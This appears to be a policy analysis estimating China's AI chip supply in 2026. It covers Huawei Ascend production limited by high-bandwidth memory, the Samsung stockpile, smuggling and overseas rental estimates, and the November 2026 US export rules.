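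Delay also creates a risk, recognized in the bill's waiver clause, that Chinese buyers will stockpile machines while allies negotiate. With the extension, they would have up to 240 days after enactment to do so, on top of the months since April.

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators had softened the servicing ban to let ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission. Senator Ruben Gallego then said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026).

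If the bill passes, it would have little effect on SMIC's best process, because SMIC already can't get EUV machines. It would mainly limit how many wafers SMIC can run through that process and how long its current machines last. In 2026, a memory shortage limited Huawei's output more than wafer supply did.

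## High-bandwidth memory and how many chips China can make

Huawei's AI chips take up only a small part of SMIC's capacity. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At the 35% yield worked out earlier for that size, about 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. About 5,000 wafers a month would therefore supply the processors for 1.5 million chips a year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and describes that estimate as conservative.

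Memory is much scarcer. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that the negotiators did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### How a memory stack comes together

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM. The maker thins the silicon to a few tens of micrometres, etches holes through it, fills the holes with copper, and stacks and joins eight, twelve or more dies. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* attributes a stack's performance to its DRAM dies, the base die underneath that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that joins them. A piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires connects the finished stack to the processor and carries far more data at once than a circuit board could.

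Each layer added to an HBM stack is another chance of failure, as is each part added to a large chip package. If each layer goes on correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure), 85% of eight-layer stacks work and 78% of twelve-layer ones. South Korean firms have spent years increasing the share of stacks that work. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best.

An AI chip needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes in eight stacks, and the smaller version of the Ascend 950DT has 96 gigabytes in four.

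### The 2024 control and the stockpile

BIS announced its control on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung, which had won little business from Western AI chip designers, shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks from Samsung in all and about 13 million from all suppliers. Buyers had months of warning because officials and the press had discussed the rule before its release. BIS had refused longer notice in 2022 because it feared such stockpiling, but in 2024 suppliers still shipped more than half the stockpile within four weeks.

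At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, or two years of production at Huawei's 2025 rate of roughly 800,000 chips. So Huawei's 2025 production is poor evidence that the memory control had failed. A teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory left at the start of 2026 to make 280,000 more 910Cs. The estimate starts from a stockpile of 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, or 208 million gigabytes, and assumes that Huawei received 80% of it, or 166 million. Huawei's production through 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including the fifth of the memory lost in packaging. That left 45 million, a fifth of which would also be lost in packaging. Each change of ten percentage points in Huawei's assumed share changes the estimate by 130,000 chips, but the stockpile runs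 out in 2026 on any reasonable share.

Smuggled memory makes up for some of this. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information about one route, which exploits a gap in the December 2024 rule. The rule bans exports of HBM by itself but classifies a finished chip by the speed of its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors so weak that nobody wants them and has packaging firms outside China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away, though many of the memory stacks crack in the process.

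The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Both South Korean companies say they comply with the rules. Its most useful detail is a Shenzhen broker's statement that one unit of HBM3E, the generation in most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. That increase is what one would expect if the stockpile were nearly gone. Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own memory.

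### From memory wafers to 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI's production model, published in September 2026, starts from SemiAnalysis estimates of the wafers that CXMT sets aside for HBM and calculates the number of finished Ascend chips from there. For Nvidia, it starts from global HBM output.

| Input | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers a month for HBM, at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
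| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of world HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

A smaller Chinese maker, XMC, adds a tenth of CXMT's output, and the model gives all of it to Huawei.

CXMT started 2026 at only 5,000 HBM wafers a month, and Epoch AI allows five months from wafer to finished chip. If CXMT increases its wafer starts by the same amount each month, about 86,000 wafers enter production between January and July, and wafers started later become chips in 2027. Assuming 30,000 wafers a month for the whole year would give 360,000. Accounting for the gradual increase and the five-month delay cuts the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four, to enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had similarly forecast two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

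The rest of Huawei's 2026 output needs a different kind of memory. Half of it is the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei appears to have designed around the HBM shortage. The 950PR probably uses a relative of LPDDR, the phone memory that CXMT makes in quantity. It reads data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
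| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as 0.76 of one. The column totals about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median of 880,000. Chips with foreign memory provide about two-fifths of that total, and chips with Chinese HBM about a seventh.

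Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is worth between six and seven of Huawei's. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei. The smuggling figures are the least certain. They come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, converted to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls them speculative.

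### Which shortage matters when

To see what China could sustain once the stockpile is gone, Epoch AI also calculates Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone. If memory is the limit, then

compute produced = usable memory × compute per gigabyte of memory

and the production gap between Nvidia and Huawei is the product of the gaps in the two terms.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
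|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9.1× |
| Total compute produced | about 200× | about 100× |

A shortage of memory accounts for most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had as much memory as Nvidia and put it into the same chips, the gap would fall from 200× to 2.7×. By 2028, having as much memory as Nvidia would still leave Huawei with a gap of 9×. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the memory shortage makes up about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and half in 2028.

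So the controls on HBM, and on the tools for making it, currently limit Chinese output the most, and the lithography controls matter more as CXMT expands. But the 9.1× partly reflects how much memory Huawei chooses to put on each chip, as well as how far SMIC is behind. The Ascend 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 950DT's 96, but only twice the computing power, so Huawei's compute per gigabyte will fall by a third. Huawei could make more chips by using less memory in each, though each would run large models less well. At some point the supply of SMIC's wafers would then become the limit.

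The estimate of Nvidia's output is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip of 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. At a terabyte per chip, the same memory supply would be enough for a quarter as many chips, and the 100× gap would shrink to roughly 25×. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20×.

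### Running models instead of training them

A model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. If a model has 40 billion active parameters stored at 8 bits each, the chip reads 40 gigabytes per token. A chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can then produce at most 100 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators serve many users at once so that they share each read of the weights. This makes arithmetic speed matter again, but the chip still has to read each user's stored context separately.

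For this kind of work, total memory speed is often a better measure than H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that rated operations per second are an incomplete measure. The H20 counts as 1.2 H100s by memory speed, but 0.15 by rated operations per second.

Measured this way, and again counting only Chinese HBM, the production gap between Nvidia and Huawei is 71× in 2026 and 32× in 2028, compared with 200× and 100× for arithmetic. In 2026 Huawei's chips get slightly more speed out of each gigabyte than Nvidia's. Chinese firms are therefore less handicapped in answering users than in training, though 32× is still enormous. The chips without HBM don't help much here. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading the user's prompt, which takes more arithmetic for each byte fetched.

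### What could break the forecast

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030. It assumes that Chinese firms start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and put 30% of them into HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity of late 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030 than in 2028, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's in the same year.

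This would still be a more than tenfold rise in two years, from just under 1 million H100e in 2028. Only part of the rise comes from memory, and the rest depends on the Ascend 980 delivering three times as much compute per gigabyte as the 960. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications. Processor supply could also become a problem. At the yield used above and a 20% gain in density, a wafer gives about 15 H100e, so 12 to 18 million H100e would take 65,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's entire advanced capacity at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields or chip designs would reduce the number of wafers needed, but logic silicon is no longer plentiful in the optimistic case.

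**CXMT could move faster.** TweakTown, citing Citrini Research, reports that CXMT will reach 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly as many as Micron, and that it builds cleanrooms in about 12 months, compared with 21 to 24 for competitors. In Epoch AI's model, HBM takes up less than a tenth of that wafer capacity. If Beijing pushed CXMT to convert 30% of the capacity to HBM by the end of 2027, China would reach the 2028 level a year early. But CXMT lacks experience and the equipment to make and join the stacks. Patel and colleagues thought well-designed sanctions could greatly slow the conversion, but noted that CXMT could still buy key etching tools from Japan and run older stacking machines at lower speed. The MATCH Act, which would cover CXMT's lithography machines, could therefore do more to limit China's memory than to limit its best processors.

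**Other designers need memory too.** Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all plan to make more AI chips, so the model lowers Huawei's share of the memory over time. This hurts Huawei but not China as a whole. If the other firms got as much compute out of each gigabyte as Huawei, total Chinese output from domestic HBM in 2028 would be around 1.4 million H100e. Google and AMD similarly add to US output beyond Nvidia's.

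**Huawei can build additional chips that don't use HBM.** The baseline of 1% of Nvidia's output excludes them. In 2026, the 950PRs, which don't use HBM, and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM total about 500,000 H100e. That is 2% of Nvidia's production and four times what Chinese HBM alone supports. Epoch AI sees no sign of more HBM-free chips in Huawei's published memory plans through 2029, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) lists an Ascend 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If the 960PR also avoids HBM and shares its processor with the 960DT, as the 950PR does with the 950DT, making 750,000 a year would nearly double the 2028 estimate.

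Smuggling would have to grow enormously to have a similar effect. Epoch AI calculates that ten times Huawei's domestic supply of memory in 2028 would raise its output to 11 million H100e, about 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or several hundred billion dollars at the $4,000 per stack that the Shenzhen broker quoted.

### Lower and higher forecasts

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in late 2025, when the Trump administration was opening H200 sales. He assumed a number of chips for each year, without modeling memory, and multiplied it by the performance in Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps.

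| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei units, McGuire's median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei units, McGuire's high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Huawei units, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire's chip count seems too low. He treated 800,000 chips as an extreme assumption for 2025, but Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both estimate that many, and he appears to have used a SemiAnalysis figure for 2026 as if it were for 2025. Doubling the number of chips hardly changes his conclusion, because Nvidia's output grows so much faster than Huawei's. His agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it seems, since both rely on the same two roadmaps.

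In the highest estimate from a serious analyst, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no obstacle. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, which is more than four times Epoch AI's figure for the year and a sixth of Nvidia's production. The estimate sets an upper limit on how many chips the memory control prevents Huawei from making. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because 5 million 910Cs would use about a fifth of the world's HBM, judging by Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's consumption, in a year when even Nvidia could not get all the HBM it wanted.

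Their actual forecast for 2026 was pessimistic about Huawei's output, and so far it looks wrong. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips unless it got more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then planned half of its 2026 production around slower memory.

### What 2026 has shown so far

Nobody has a full count of the year's shipments yet. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, which matches Epoch AI's median. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokers' notes and so a weak source, says the 950PR is in mass production, with a target of about 750,000 for the year. The brokers expect volume supply of the 950DT only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and they attribute this timing to limited production capacity, not a lack of demand.

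Progress on Chinese HBM has been slow as well. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that CXMT was making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E. In late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) found that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a maker it didn't name.

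The estimate of 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 therefore looks too high. Without any of them, Huawei would make about 710,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's output instead of nearly 4%. The unnamed memory could come from a better domestic source than outsiders know of, or it could be foreign stacks.

Huawei has moved up the launch of its next chip, the 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), which also reports Huawei's admission that supply cannot keep up with demand. An early launch does little for total output while memory is short. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), so the Chinese HBM that would fill 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs would fill only 80,000 960DTs, and total compute would fall by a third. This may be why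 Huawei reportedly told customers that the 960DT would use mostly South Korean memory.

Satellite images offer a partial check on the chip counts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. It uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then calculates how many chips they could run, assuming each building was filled with the Ascends on sale four months before it opened. It estimates about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

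That is 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 (an estimated 907,000), which is plausible for a flagship site. This share can't confirm the sales figures, because the estimate of which chips are at the site is based on them. In Epoch AI's production model, the memory stockpile runs out after about 1.04 million 910Cs, so most of it had probably been used by spring.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has a capacity of about 1.1 million H100e, roughly 14 times Horinger's. That is more compute than all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 combined.

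Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the computing capacity of each building on the campus. The total grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and another building should bring it to 104,000 by the end of this year. The only other building under construction in August will use Ascend 950s, and Epoch AI expects it to add 37,000 H100e in early 2028.

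## Foreign chips that Chinese developers still use

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use American chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in foreign data centers. ChinaTalk estimated the total from all these sources at 2.8 million H100e as of roughly the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
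| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk study estimated the total from the compute that Chinese firms would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same result, though ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 runs at about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with 1.8 million for the chips inside China in the table. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, the total is half that, or about 0.8 million H100e.

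### Licensed chips

Nvidia's H20 makes up almost half of the licensed imports. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms bought 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, equivalent to 224,000 H100e. The chips cost almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 each. By memory speed they equal about 1.8 million H100s, so for answering users they were a much bigger supply than the table shows. Another quarter of the licensed imports is 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold in the year before BIS closed the link-speed loophole. Most of the rest are older A100s and A800s.

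Since then Washington has allowed the H20 again and opened the way for the H200, but few of these chips have reached China. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, although it holds some licences. It also cites a Reuters report of 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 has the same rated computing speed as an H100, so these chips have more compute than all the licensed imports to date, and about two-thirds of the compute Huawei should produce in 2026.

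### How Chinese the Chinese chips are

Huawei's Ascend chips account for 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents from Chinese designers. Alibaba's T-Head adds about 70,000, Cambricon 44,000, and Hygon, Baidu and several smaller firms the remainder. ChinaTalk sorts these chips by designer, so the breakdown doesn't show where they came from.

TSMC made many of the processor dies in Huawei's Ascend chips but says it did not know who they were for. The nominal customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo has denied any business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials said TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies and that Huawei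 had all of them by then.

ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. TSMC's dies could have filled nearly all of these chips, but they did not fill every one, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies and some TSMC dies must have been faulty or still in stock. But the memory in these chips was also foreign, as the previous section described, so hardly any Ascend sold by the end of 2025 was entirely Chinese-made.

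Chinese developers cannot easily get chips from this source at the same scale again. Foundries must now presume that an advanced chip from an unfamiliar designer is a restricted data-center chip, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### Why one estimate says 5 percent and another 10

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's summary page for its work on national shares, reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. The two figures measure different things, so both can be right.

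The 5% covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers own. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese designers. The world total was about 20 million H100e, so each group can be added in turn. (The smuggling figure here is Epoch AI's, which is higher than ChinaTalk's.)

| What counts as Chinese | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by Chinese firms | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
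| With other Chinese designers' chips | 1.3 million | 6 to 7% |
| With smuggled chips | 2.0 million | 10% |
| With chips rented abroad | 3.0 million | 15% |

Epoch AI based the 10% figure on customs records and Chinese production, so it reflects where chips are located, regardless of who owns them. The customs records probably include many smuggled chips, because importing them breaks American law but not Chinese law, and Chinese customs officers therefore have no reason to omit them. However, the smuggling estimate is so uncertain that the close match with the third row is partly luck.

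The size of the compute gap depends on which row is used. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, or 14 million H100e. That is 13 times what Chinese firms own on the narrowest count, but less than five times what they can use on the widest. Some of the rented chips belong to those same five companies, which lowers the second ratio slightly. Leaving out every other American owner makes that ratio too low.

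### Counting smuggled chips at both ends

Smuggled chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains and then sold to buyers in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the flow separately at each stage.

Epoch AI collected the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists described in 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and two cases make up nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company that sent most of them on to China. That is about 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are equal to about 111,000 H100e. The remaining cases involve brokers and small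 companies that moved between a handful and 10,000 chips.

Epoch AI adjusts this total in both directions. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have arrived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, but other passages in the indictment imply that at least half of the servers in the case went there, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. It also reduces the figures from all the reports by about a fifth to account for inaccuracy.

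Epoch AI then has to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Its median estimate is that investigators and reporters detected 25% of smuggling, with a 90% range of 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. It drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects better detection for chips than for other contraband because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

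The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of 25%, that median implies that about 130,000 H100e of the detected chips reached China, a little under half of those alleged. With that 130,000 held fixed, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and 220,000 at 60%. Most of the width of the range therefore comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips.

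The resale method uses sales inside China, where dealers can sell these chips openly. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Some sellers had a few dozen chips, while one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, a method it took from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000 chips.

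Epoch AI raises the upper limit on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when Washington had blocked the H20. The Financial Times traced more than $1 billion of smuggled chips to those months, with one seller handling nearly $400 million. Epoch AI then assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers a reporter could find, and scales up its estimate to include the rest. This method gives 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

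Epoch AI averages the simulated results of the two methods, giving more weight to diversion. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggling supplied about a third of the compute inside China. The combined range is narrower than the range from either method alone. This would be fully justified only if the two methods made unrelated errors, but they share some evidence. Several brokers appear in both sets of cases, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

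### How the smuggling estimates compare

| H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's yearly medians do not quite add up to its total, as medians of skewed distributions generally don't.)

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used that estimate, but ChinaTalk counted every chip as an H100, while Epoch AI adjusted for the weaker A100s among them and got 103,000 H100 equivalents. For 2025, the two estimates differ mainly in their mix of chip models. Epoch AI thinks about half the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, so its average chip is equivalent to 1.7 H100s, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's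 estimate.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, since ChinaTalk used the CNAS result and Epoch AI used half of the CNAS method. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in December 2026, gives a much larger figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the power that chips use, so the figure must be converted before it can be compared with the other estimates. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. Blackwells do more arithmetic per watt, so if all the chips were Blackwells, the figure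 would be nearer 1.8 million H100e.

That is two or three times Epoch AI's median, but it probably covers most of an additional year. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026 in public statistics alone. The chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases cost $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, and at those prices $11 billion would buy 600,000 to 700,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 gives about 1.3 million, which is within the converted range. If both estimates are roughly right, smugglers moved about as much compute in 2026 as in the previous two years combined.

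China's customs service records where a server was made, while Taiwan's records where it was sent. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. This gap alone shows only that servers take indirect routes, which is legal for ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence that some of the servers are restricted, because those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

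Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy around 200,000 H100 equivalents, nearly a third of Epoch AI's total for smuggled chips.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk questions how well they work in very large clusters, where some part is always failing.

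### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents chips sends its code and data to a data center over the internet and gets the results back. Until November 2026 this was generally lawful because BIS did not count it as an export, though there were exceptions for some military and intelligence uses and for companies under sanctions. As 황 (2026) explains in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia could not get some chips without a licence, but a Malaysian or American operator could buy them and rent them to the firm. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies could even build data centers in the United States and use them from China.

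Some dispute that all of it was legal. BIS made assertions about the status of earlier rentals in the November rule, but Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "contestable".

The amount of compute that Chinese companies use abroad is the least certain number in this account. ChinaTalk started its estimate with known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It added Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, allowed for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered projects. It also asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say.

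Other estimates are only loosely consistent with ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100e. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute, against 36% in ChinaTalk's count. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that rentals would reach about one million H100e at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. ChinaTalk's figure is for about a year before the first of those dates, so if rentals were growing that fast, it should have been well under a million. Either ChinaTalk's multiplier for hidden projects is too high or the think tank missed some rentals.

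Chinese firms seem able to use rented chips overseas for large training runs, though ChinaTalk also doubted this because of the delay in sending data over such distances. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results with one another inside the data center, so it matters little how far away the engineers are. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. Two better reasons for caution are that a million H100e spread over dozens of sites can't act as one cluster, and that China restricts sending users' data abroad.

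### November 2026

On 9 November, Bloomberg published new findings about Megaspeed. Nvidia says it banned all sales to the company in June 2025, but Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300s five months later, for roughly $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia also underreported to US officials, by 50,000, the number of chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

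Accounts of the official investigation into Megaspeed differ. Stanciuc (2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. EconoTimes (2026) attributes the pause to a Justice Department request and adds that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating in 2024, inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025, and then passed the lead to Justice, which is running a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

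The BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November.

BIS also added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, in a notice filed on 23 November for publication on the 25th. Firms on the list need a licence for any item covered by American export law, and BIS will normally refuse to grant these companies one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place.

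Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that less access to advanced chips could make a future model take longer to develop, and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba had just reported a 60% rise in quarterly capital spending and warned that the rules could affect its data center plans abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Its chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target.

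Lenders and suppliers have pulled back further than the law currently requires. Four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, are delayed or lack lenders, though nobody has reported a cancellation (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues write that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

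This does not yet show that Chinese firms have lost compute they already had. Operators above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and Morrison Foerster gives the penalty for missing that date as "future export restrictions". An operator that already has enough chips might keep its Chinese customers and forgo new chips. The early effect is on growth in rentals. If rentals had risen to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, as the Institute for Progress projected, the increase alone would have been twice Huawei's expected output for 2026.

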